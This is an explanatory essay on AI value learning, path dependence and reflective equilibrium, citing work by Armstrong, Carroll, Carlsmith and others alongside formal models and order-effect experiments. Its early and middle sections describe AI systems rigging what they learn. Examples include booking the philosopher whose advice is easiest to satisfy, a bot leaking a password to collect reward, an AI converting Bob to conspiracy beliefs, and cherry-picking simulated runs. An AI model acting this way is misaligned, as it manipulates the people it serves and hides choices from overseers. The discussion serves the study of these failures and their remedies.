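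Until the person in the birthday example is ninety-nine, Long's converts and Kurtz's converts want the same things, such as good health and no early death, so an AI that acts only on agreement can provide them without taking a side. After that, withholding the treatment would end the person's life and rule out any later choice, while giving it would leave them free to refuse it next year. An AI whose rule is to keep options open will therefore give the treatment, and if it follows that rule every year, the person will live as long as Kurtz would have recommended.

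## When the system learning the values also chooses the arguments

An AI that chooses the arguments may well gain from a skewed answer, unlike designers who skew it by putting three copies of Kurtz's argument in the pool.

Suppose an AI books appointments for the person in *Humans are not agents*, and its designers reward it for satisfying whichever wishes the person ends up endorsing. Whoever the person meets first, Professor Long or Paul Kurtz, will persuade them for good. Long would persuade them to endorse their long-term wishes, which the AI can satisfy completely, for a score of 1.0, by providing a good life that ends at a hundred. Kurtz would persuade them to endorse their short-term wishes, which the AI can satisfy only to 0.6, because it will eventually fail to provide another year of life. The AI therefore books Long, and it would do so even if the person had been drifting towards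 Kurtz's view for decades, because its reward depends only on the wishes they end up endorsing.

This is *rigging*, which means steering the value-learning process towards values that are easier to satisfy. The AI can do this without lying to anyone, even if Long's arguments are good.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related problem, in which an agent that acts on its current values while learning new ones has a motive to interfere with the learning. Armstrong's agent is protecting its existing values, whereas the booking AI will take any values that are easy to satisfy.

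A small increase in what an AI can do may be enough to give it an incentive to rig what it learns. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that controls access to the private part of an online forum and earns a reward for admitting users who know the password. (*Wireheading* is tampering with one's own reward.) If the bot can only ask for the password, it learns whether each user knows it. If it can send any message, its best plan is to tell everybody the password and then ask for it. Letting an AI write a simulated person's reading list, rather than hand over a fixed one, expands its options in the same way.

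A reader of the post objected that the forum's owner wanted to admit authorised people, and that knowing the password was a poor proxy for being authorised. One could similarly object that agreeing with Long after an hour in his office is a poor proxy for valuing what he recommends.

### A child asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who learns to want it scores 10, while one who learns to want medicine scores 1.

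A reward function $R$ gives a score to each complete history $h$, meaning everything the agent does and observes from start to finish. A *reward-learning process* $\rho$ gives each candidate reward function a probability, depending on the history. The average of the candidates, weighted by probability, is

$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R.$$

The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't predictably shift this average. Formally, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of $e_\rho$ must be the same for every policy the agent could follow from then on.

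*Uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. It requires that facts outside the agent's control determine the right reward function, so that the agent can only find out what it is. Write $\mu$ for a possible environment, $\xi$ for the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in, and $\eta$ for a rule that assigns reward functions to environments. The process is uninfluenceable if some $\eta$ satisfies

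$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

Which conditions hold depends on what the child believes about the parents. If the child knows that they agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable because both parents would give the same answer. If the child thinks that each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. The child still influences the result, though, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which of them the child asked. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable because the child can choose the career by choosing the parent. The AI booking philosophers is in the same position, since it knows what Long and Kurtz will each recommend.

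Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart under which an agent would behave identically, if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child with two independent parents, the counterpart includes a world where both parents say "banker" but the correct goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Such goals average out to the ordinary ones across the worlds that the child can't tell apart, but they don't resemble advice a parent would give.

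An unriggable process can also let an agent reverse its goal. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides which side the agent will play at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the goal. Either way there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for White, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an AI that couldn't change how often people come to agree with Long might still arrange for them to agree when long-term wishes are easiest to satisfy.

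Processes that are unriggable but influenceable are also fragile, as *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she will say "banker", while staying at 50% about the father. The child can now raise the odds of banking by asking her instead of him. In the post's stable version, a ghost with its own opinion about the child's career will possess whichever parent the child asks, so reading the ghost's diary would change the odds for both parents equally.

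In the case of the two philosophers, a person with steady considered values would take the place of the ghost. Long and Kurtz would each lead that person to the same conclusion, so learning about one conversation would help the AI predict the other. The person in the birthday example has no such steady view for the two conversations to reveal.

### Worse by both kinds of wish

Suppose that the journey to Long's office is miserable and sets the person back by 0.3 on either kind of wish. Suppose also that the choice of meeting doesn't affect how well the AI could later serve either kind. The AI still books Long, because 1.0 minus 0.3 is 0.7, which is more than 0.6. Booking Kurtz would have been better by the standard of either long-term or short-term wishes, because it would have spared the person the journey. The AI would make the same worse choice for any setback below 0.4.

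Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, and prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never does it. An optimal agent with a riggable process doesn't always do it, but one can always relabel the candidate reward functions, without changing the structure of the process, so that the optimal agent does.

They also trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares, where each move carries a penalty of 0.1. Money for the banker lies just north of the start, and a stethoscope for the doctor lies just south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The standard agent gives each career a 50% chance until it reaches the first parent, then adopts the goal that parent names. The researchers compared it with an agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent asked her.

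When the standard agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walked to the mother, heard the expected answer and walked back to the money, scoring 9.5. The other agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them, so it kept its half-and-half goal, took the money and expected a score of 4.9. Judged by the parents' answer, it scored −0.1, while the other agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to say either career, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, while the other agent went to the mother and averaged 5.0.

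The mother's word was the standard in these tests only because the researchers chose it. If they had chosen the father's, the agent that went to him in the last test would have been right. The pointless walk and the refusal to ask would have been failures under either choice.

### Letting a hypothetical coin decide

The comparison agent uses a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If an agent's goal is whatever somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it says. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. But if the goal is what somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, then nothing the agent writes makes any difference. To apply this to any learning process, the designers pick a default policy $\pi$, which the agent doesn't have to follow, and define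 the goal by what the agent would have learned under it:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

For the birthday example, let the default policy be to toss a fair coin and book Long on heads and Kurtz on tails. Write $R_L$ for the satisfaction of long-term wishes and $R_S$ for the satisfaction of short-term ones. The AI's goal is then

$$\tfrac12R_L+\tfrac12R_S,$$

whomever it books. It can no longer change its goal by sending the person to Long, so the incentive to rig has gone. Nobody actually tosses the coin. A real toss, carried out before the AI started, would have settled on one philosopher, and the AI would only have to find out which. With the hypothetical toss, there is no result to find out and the mixture is permanent.

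The mixture doesn't guarantee that the AI will serve both kinds of wish. If the two kinds exclude each other, serving the long-term wishes scores 0.5 (half of 1.0) and serving the short-term ones scores 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the AI still acts as Long would advise. If a compromise gives each kind of wish seven-tenths of its maximum, it scores 0.56, so the AI chooses the compromise.

So the result depends on the coin's odds, which the designers chose. In the case without a compromise, short-term wishes win only if their weight exceeds 0.625, so a coin that favours Kurtz two times in three would reverse the outcome. The designers also chose the scale, and if they had scored each kind of wish as a share of the best the AI could achieve for it, both maximums would be 1.0 and a fair coin would produce a tie.

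A designer who doesn't want to choose the philosopher by coin flip could use the one the person would have met if the AI had never existed. This would leave the person's life as it was, but it would let something as arbitrary as a bus timetable decide their values. The designer can't default to doing nothing either, because the person has to meet somebody.

Another choice, besides the default, is where to start. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong says one could start with people's low-level values and fit them to their meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and adjust the low-level values to match. He doesn't know which would work better.

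The remedy also restricts later changes. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Settling so much in advance is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's plan for people's volition to replace the programmers' first attempt. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

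### What changes when the listener is a simulation

A simulated meeting leaves the living person unchanged until somebody acts on the result, but somebody still chooses what the simulated person hears. If the AI makes that choice, and its reward depends on satisfying the verdict, it gains 0.4 by picking Long, as it did with the living person.

Simulation may even make rigging easier. A living person remembers the AI's earlier attempts to persuade them, and may grow suspicious. A fresh copy remembers nothing, so the AI can try one opening after another and report the run that produced the easiest values. If each opening has an independent one-in-ten chance of producing them, the chance that at least one of thirty does is

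$$1-0.9^{30}\approx 0.96.$$

The transcript the AI hands over would be genuine, and every argument in it might be sound, but a reader couldn't know about the runs the AI left out.

One safeguard is to fix the full schedule of runs before the AI can influence it, and to count every run. The AI's goal is then defined by a specified computation, whose verdict it can estimate but not change. The AI also has a reason to estimate accurately, because it scores badly if its guess differs from the true verdict. It would have no such reason if its designers rewarded it for satisfying its own estimate. Several existing designs also prevent the AI from changing the verdict. Christiano's 2012 scheme specifies a single computation, and QACI starts from a day that was over before the AI acted.

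None of this makes the verdict less arbitrary. If the fixed schedule contains only one meeting, with Long, the goal is uninfluenceable but still depends on who drew up the schedule. The safeguard stops the AI from exploiting the person's path dependence, but the designers can still exploit it, perhaps without noticing.

### Preferences that the AI changes as it acts

Once an AI acts on a verdict, it affects a living person whose preferences keep changing, partly because of what the AI does. In the standard model of decision-making, an agent's action leads to a new state of the world and earns a reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens. The agent's action can change $\theta$, so the same event can be good by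 the person's earlier standards and bad by their later ones.

In one of their examples, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100, so three exposures total +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and looks at least three steps ahead, will always convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

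The paper also has a theorem that closely fits the case of the two philosophers, about a person whose preferences can change only once, and permanently. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that maximises the ratings the person gives as they go along will always cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose someone living by Kurtz's advice rates each year at 0.6 and would rate each year at 1.0 after converting to Long's. Even if the conversion were an ordeal that took 3 points off their total, the higher ratings would make up the loss within eight years.

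Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but loses a website its readers' trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried systems that plan further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

They then compare eight objectives that such an AI could have, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
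|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI can use any influence, since the earlier person has no say |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them develop further, and may still influence them |
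| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as the AI leaves their development unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The AI is less capable and can still use clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version, and the AI may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | If the versions disagree, doing nothing may be the only option left |

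Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, and Carroll and colleagues regard this training as close to the final reward objective. A model trained this way can do well by flattering the people who compare its answers.

They class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, and the same goes for any design that treats a simulated person's verdict as final. Their example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows what can go wrong even when the chosen version is the right one. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing even after it finds that he now hates it. If a simulated person concluded after a thousand years that a life of poetry was best, the living person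 might end up like Derek.

The mathematics doesn't determine whose evaluation should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can make the same numbers look harmless or even good. If Bob hated his first month of running and loved every month after it, few people would call the AI that nagged him a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change. But an advanced AI might have much more power than a friend to choose which wishes you end up with.

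### When the AI does the philosophy itself

An AI can influence the answer without arranging any meetings. Suppose it has learned from ordinary cases what someone means by "manipulation", and must decide whether a quite new way of talking to them would count. It takes over the philosopher's role when it reasons from the old cases to the new one. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that advanced AIs will have to do this often. He works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

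He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because there may be no single correct way to extend a moral practice to a new case, such as whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care a great deal that an AI extends the practice their way, even if they can't say what that way is. He adds that different people might extend the same values differently, so we would have to ask whose philosophy an AI should follow, just as we ask whose wishes it should serve.

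Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it, and about how anyone could check. Checking is hard because ethics, unlike forecasting, never produces an outcome to compare the answers with.

Manipulation is his main example, because he thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and philosophers don't yet understand well where persuasion becomes manipulation. An AI trying to behave well can't always rely on asking a person what counts as manipulation. There may be no time, or the case may be too complicated for a person to follow. Or the AI may foresee that one way of asking will get answer A and another will get answer B. The AI is then in the scheduler's position, and asking the person won't keep it from manipulating them.

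That last case also causes trouble for his definition. If one way of asking leads the person to endorse one style of reasoning on reflection, and another way leads them to endorse its rival, then both styles are human-like. An AI with full knowledge of how people reason would still have to pick between them. In practice, its developers would already have made that choice during training, through the examples they chose and the answers they rewarded. That may be better than letting the AI pick whichever style makes its task easiest, but it gives the developers the same kind of influence over the answer as someone who chooses which philosopher the person talks to.

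Carlsmith doesn't think that AIs need to get all of this exactly right. People constantly make philosophical mistakes and still get by, and an AI with a slightly alien idea of honesty might still be honest wherever it matters. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, which requires little subtle philosophy, and then use their help with the harder questions. This seems sensible for questions that can wait, such as how to govern space. But he concedes that manipulation is more urgent, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

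He suggests training AIs on good examples of philosophical reasoning, especially examples of someone applying a principle to a new case in real life, rather than the broader theoretical arguments found in most academic papers. He also suggests letting AIs try to reach reflective equilibrium in a safely contained setting and studying what happens. Researchers could start such an AI from the same views many times and vary only the order of the cases it considers. If it reached different conclusions, they would know that its reasoning was path dependent before anyone relied on it to work out a person's values.

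## Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have already run a much simpler version of this experiment, using programs that imitate a person seeking reflective equilibrium. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a "characteristic back and forth" between a person's commitments and the theory meant to systematise them. That description leaves open when to give up a judgement and when to give up a principle. A program needs a rule for this, and once it has one, anybody can count the end points that reflection reaches.

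### Scoring a combination of views

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments that link them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. They may have no view on some sentences, and their commitments may conflict indirectly, but they never accept both a sentence and its negation. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them.

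Suppose someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone fits the judgements about the judge and the bridge, but it forbids diverting the trolley. The person therefore has to give up either the principle or the judgement about diverting the trolley.

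The model chooses by scoring every combination of commitments $C$ and theory $T$, given the initial commitments $C_0$:

$$Z=\alpha_A A(C,T)+\alpha_S S(T)+\alpha_F F(C\mid C_0).$$

*Account*, $A$, is how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. *Systematicity*, $S$, is higher when a few principles imply a lot. *Faithfulness*, $F$, is how much of the starting view survives. The three weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. With $n$ sentences, not counting negations, the formulas are

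$$A=1-\left(\frac{a}{n}\right)^2,\qquad S=1-\left(\frac{p-1}{q}\right)^2,\qquad F=1-\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2.$$

The value $a$ is the sum of one point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on. The theory has $p$ principles and $q$ sentences in its content, and $f$ is the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or reversed. Because of the squares, the first mismatch adds very little to the penalty and each further one adds more.

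The person first picks the theory that scores best with their initial commitments. Then they keep that theory and pick the commitments that score best with it, and they repeat the two steps until neither changes anything. The program breaks ties at random. No step can lower the score and there are only finitely many combinations, so Beisbart and colleagues can prove that the process always stops, though it may not always stop in the same place.

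### One run with two possible endings

Their small example has seven sentences and weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The sentences have no content, but they can be fitted to the case of the hundredth birthday. Let $s_1$ be Professor Long's principle that long-term wishes come first, and $s_2$ Paul Kurtz's principle that short-term wishes do. The other five are particular judgements. Long's principle implies $s_3$, $s_4$, $s_5$ and the negation of $s_6$. Kurtz's implies $s_5$, $s_6$, $s_7$ and the negation of $s_4$. So $s_4$ could be "my life should end at a hundred", $s_6$ "at ninety-nine I should get another year", and $s_5$ something both philosophers accept, such as "I should look after my health".

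The person starts out accepting all five particular judgements and neither principle. One possible run goes like this:

| Step | What the person does | Score $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts a theory with two principles, $s_2$ and $s_3$ | 0.9705 |
| 2 | Accepts everything the theory implies, which means reversing $s_4$ | 0.9867 |
| 3 | Removes $s_3$ from the theory | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Gives up $s_3$ as a judgement too | 0.9918 |

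At first, the theory scores better with $s_3$ as an extra principle, because Kurtz's principle alone would contradict $s_4$ and leave $s_3$ unexplained. By step 3 everything else fits, one mismatch lowers the score very little, and Kurtz's principle alone scores better because it is simpler. Nothing changes after step 4. The person agrees with Kurtz and no longer thinks their life should end at a hundred.

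But at step 1, a theory made up of Long's principle and $s_7$ would have scored the same. If the random tie-break had picked that theory, the person would have sided with Long, given up the wish for another year at ninety-nine, and finished with the same score of 0.9918. In both runs the person takes the best available step every time, by a standard that never changes. So path dependence doesn't require a persuasive speaker or a lapse in reasoning, though in this example it does require evenly balanced starting views. If the person had begun by rejecting another year at ninety-nine, they would have ended up siding with Long.

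The weights also affect the result. The person takes step 3 only because systematicity has a higher weight than account, and step 4 only because the weight of account (0.35) is more than three times that of faithfulness (0.10). Someone slightly more attached to their starting views would keep $s_3$ without any principle to support it. If account has a weight of 0.55 and systematicity 0.35, the run stops after step 2. A better combination exists under those weights, but to reach it the person would have to drop $s_3$ from the theory and the commitments at once, and the rules allow them to change only one at a time.

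Here the weight of simplicity, which Carlsmith thought very hard to justify, is a number, $\alpha_S$, that somebody has to set. Beisbart and colleagues discuss whether it belongs to the method itself, depends on the topic or is up to the person, but they don't settle the question.

### How often runs end in the same place

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model under a wide range of conditions. One of them had already used it to study convergence. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each with seven sentences, and gave each network two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 set-ups. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. When there was a tie, he followed every branch. He counted an end point only if no other combination of theory and commitments scored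 higher and the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

In 13,621 of the set-ups, at least one run reached such an end point. Of these set-ups, 10,440 (77%) had only one end point and the rest had several, although their runs differed only in how the program broke ties. Different starting points led to the same end point much less often. In 2,444 networks, each of the two starting points led to exactly one end point, and the two end points matched in 648 of these (27%).

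These percentages leave out the nearly half of all set-ups in which no run met the standard. Leaving them out is reasonable for a philosopher who wants to know whether reflection at its best converges, but an AI that has to act on somebody's values can't leave out the people whose reflection goes badly. The networks are also random, with letters in place of sentences, so we can't infer from the 77% how often a real person's reflection would have a single end point.

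He also checked whether the two starting points in a network came closer together even when they didn't meet. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets of views without contradiction, rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this increase is automatic, because a self-contradictory view counts as incompatible with everything and reflection removes the contradictions. About one in six of the pairs that were compatible at the start became incompatible.

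Critics of reflective equilibrium sometimes claim that it can justify anything. To test this, he took 30 networks and tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments in each. In a typical network, about 870 of these sets reached a qualifying end point, but there were only 22 distinct end points. Even so, in every network, each sentence was accepted at some end point and rejected at another. The end points reached from a single set of initial commitments almost never included both acceptance and rejection of every sentence (8 cases out of 30,879). That figure is the most relevant to a simulated person, because every run would start from the same saved state. If designers used scans from several days, the starting commitments would differ slightly, which would leave more room for disagreement.

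He then repeated the simulations with other weights:

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | One start has a single end point | Two starts share an end point | Typical number of end points in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

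Two people are less likely to end up agreeing when faithfulness has a high weight and systematicity a low one, presumably because each keeps more of their original view. One person's runs agree with each other around four times in five, and the weights make much less difference to this rate. So choosing weights that bring different people together probably won't do much to reduce path dependence for one person.

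### Choosing the best state directly

Reflection can stop short of the highest-scoring combination, so designers might prefer to compute that combination directly. Beisbart and colleagues note that philosophers haven't settled whether a view is justified by the steps that led to it or by how good it is at the end. If a view is justified by how good it is at the end, skipping the steps would lose nothing.

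However, it wouldn't reliably produce a single answer. Freivogel and Cacean ran 576,000 set-ups, with networks of six to nine sentences, 36 combinations of weights and four versions of the model. In their chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, two or more combinations tie for the highest score in 58% of set-ups. This figure includes tied combinations that no run would reach, so it isn't comparable with the 23% above. Some of the ties may come from the formula for systematicity, which gives the maximum value to any theory with a single principle, however little follows from it.

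Computing the best combination also quickly becomes impractical as sentences are added. Each sentence can be accepted, rejected or left open, so $n$ sentences allow $3^n$ sets of commitments. A reconstruction of one well-known article on trolley cases needs 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion sets. Even the original step-by-step process has to search through all of them whenever the person revises their commitments.

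Freivogel and Cacean therefore tried a version in which the person changes their mind about only one sentence at a time, which is also closer to how people think. According to *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, another of their chapters, 75% of runs of the original model ended at a highest-scoring combination, but only 35% of runs of the one-at-a-time version did. The one-at-a-time version did worse as the number of sentences increased. Someone who thinks in small steps can easily get stuck with a view that every small change would make worse, although a larger change would improve it.

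Even when every branch was tried, the original model reached only 49% of the highest-scoring combinations, and the one-at-a-time version reached 27%. If a designer reruns a simulated person many times and sees the same ending each time, there may still be equally good endings that the person's way of reflecting never reaches.

The squares in the formulas also matter. Freivogel and Cacean tried versions without them, so that every mismatch counts the same. Whichever of account and faithfulness has the higher weight then settles each conflict between the theory and an initial commitment. If account does, the best combinations always have a perfect fit between theory and commitments, and if faithfulness does, they always keep every initial commitment. Beisbart and colleagues didn't argue for the squares, but leaving them out would replace a gradual trade-off with an all-or-nothing choice.

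### Meeting cases one at a time

In all these versions the person knows every sentence and argument from the beginning. They may choose between tied theories, but they don't hear Long's argument first and Kurtz's later. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model in which each agent starts with a rule and meets cases one at a time, which is closer to the situation of the two philosophers. A case is a string of yes-or-no features. For example, in a set of stories about whether Emma knows that she has a diamond in her pocket, one feature might be whether a thief tried to steal it and failed.

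When the agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its rule, it can ignore the intuition, put the case aside for later, change the rule, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit the rule. Baumgaertner and Lassiter illustrate this with Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who start from the same place and consider the same cases. At the first conflict, Tweedledee ignores his intuition and Tweedledum changes his rule. Both have applied the method correctly, but they go on to the next case with different rules.

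In the simulations, agents on their own tended to diverge. Giving them the same intuitions, starting rules or strategy for handling conflicts limited this, but they could still diverge with a lot of this support. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ask mainly whether a community would come to agree. But their agents don't influence one another, so two agents with the same rule and the same intuitions are equivalent to two runs of one simulated person. The result therefore also applies to a single reasoner, and it suggests that fixing the saved state and the list of cases may not be enough to produce the same answer each time. The designers would also have to fix how the person responds to each conflict, and a real person might respond differently on different days.

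Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made it easy for each agent to reach an equilibrium, and they argue that real people, in less ideal conditions, won't converge more effectively. They make one important exception for interaction between people, which they think probably helps where real communities do agree. This seems right, but it is only partly encouraging for proposals that give a simulated person companions. A group can agree because its members correct one another's mistakes, or because the rest give in to whoever argues most forcefully.

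### When the person thinks of something new

The person in these models can't add to the list of sentences. Beisbart and colleagues describe several ways to make the model more realistic, such as letting people hold some commitments more firmly than others, or including background theories that the principles must not contradict. Even with these changes, the person would still be choosing among sentences that somebody wrote in advance.

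Real reflection often resolves a conflict by introducing a new distinction. The person with the three judgements about the judge, the trolley and the bridge might come to think that what matters is whether a plan uses the victim as a means. Framing the innocent person and pushing the man off the bridge both do this, but diverting the trolley doesn't, because the plan would work just as well if nobody were on the other track. With this idea, the person can keep all three judgements and have a principle that explains them. In a model without this idea on its list, the same person would have to give up a judgement or do without a single principle. New ideas can also create conflicts, so it is hard to say whether leaving them out makes the models overstate or understate path dependence. In Christiano's 2012 scheme, where the simulated person reflects for centuries, a large part of the outcome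 could depend on which new ideas occurred to them first.

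## Experiments on people: order, wording and the persuader

The agents in these models change their minds according to programmed rules, and real people may be steadier or easier to sway. To test this, researchers have changed the order in which people judge cases, the wording of the options, and the advice people read.

### Which case comes first

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training protects people from order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of moral cases, in varying order, to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Two of the cases were trolley dilemmas with a runaway boxcar. In Switch, the bystander diverts the boxcar, and in Push, the bystander pushes a man into its path.

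People who judged Push first tended to call it bad, and then to call flipping the switch about equally bad. People who judged Switch first tended to accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man. Joanna Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014) tabulates the percentages for this and other experiments. In its table, 70% of respondents rated killing as a means and killing as a side effect equally when cases like Push came first, compared with 54% when cases like Switch came first.

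Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that until the early 2010s, experimenters had tested almost nobody with philosophical training. Defenders of philosophers' intuitions could therefore reply that experts would do better. In this experiment, however, all three groups showed order effects of similar size, and the effects were no smaller among philosophers with a doctorate who specialised or were competent in ethics. So a simulated person who spends years becoming as good at moral philosophy as a professor might still be sensitive to the order of the cases.

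The direction of the order effect also varied between pairs of cases. One pair compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer them your own. Among philosophers, 38% rated the two equally when the snatching came first, and 25% when the failure to help came first. In a similar pair about oxygen, the effect was reversed, with 17% rating the two equally when the act came first and 29% when the omission came first. So designers can't measure the order effect on one pair of cases and subtract it from the results for another.

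### Principles chosen after the cases

At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the distinction between using a victim as a means and harming them as a side effect, which could reconcile the usual trolley judgements. The *doctrine of double effect* is the principle that using the victim as a means is worse, and many philosophers reject it.

Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post about the experiment, gives the results. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. A second pair of cases concerned moral luck, as when two people drive home drunk and only one kills somebody. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to see a difference between the cases, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when the order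 discouraged it. Among the ethics specialists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

These numbers are more troubling for anyone hoping for convergence than the ratings of single cases, because all the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they reached the question about the doctrine. Only the order of the cases differed, yet the philosophers ended up with different principles, which is path dependence in the strict sense, though over a single questionnaire.

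Schwitzgebel thought that many philosophers had let the order of the cases influence their judgements and then picked a principle to justify those judgements. A commenter, Jeremy Pierce, objected that this treats the proper method as a fallacy. Pierce is a particularist, so he thinks that judgements about particular cases come first and that philosophers should look for principles that fit them. Schwitzgebel replied that a person might well reach the truth by justifying a judgement afterwards. He was concerned that something the philosophers themselves wouldn't endorse had such a large influence on which principles they picked. Both descriptions fit reflective equilibrium, in which whatever influenced the judgements also influences the principles.

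However, the effect on the doctrine did not appear again when Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test with new participants in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when Push or a similar case did, a difference that could easily be chance. The new questionnaire left out the moral luck cases, and half the participants were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original and didn't already know of such research, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke. The earlier results were also confusing, because order affected philosophers' views on two of the three principles and other people's views only on the third.

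The second experiment did find that the choice of cases could affect principles. Some participants saw Push, and others saw Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. The researchers then asked about harming one person face to face to help several. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% called this morally better than doing it at a distance, against 22% of those who had seen Push. This gives designers another reason to worry about what they put in the pool, though it isn't path dependence, because the two groups had read different material.

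### More expertise and more time

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 experiment to make the order effect go away. They emailed philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States that they had not contacted before. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

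The table gives the average ratings. In the last column, $d$ is the difference between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Case | Rating when it came first | Rating when it came second | Effect size $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

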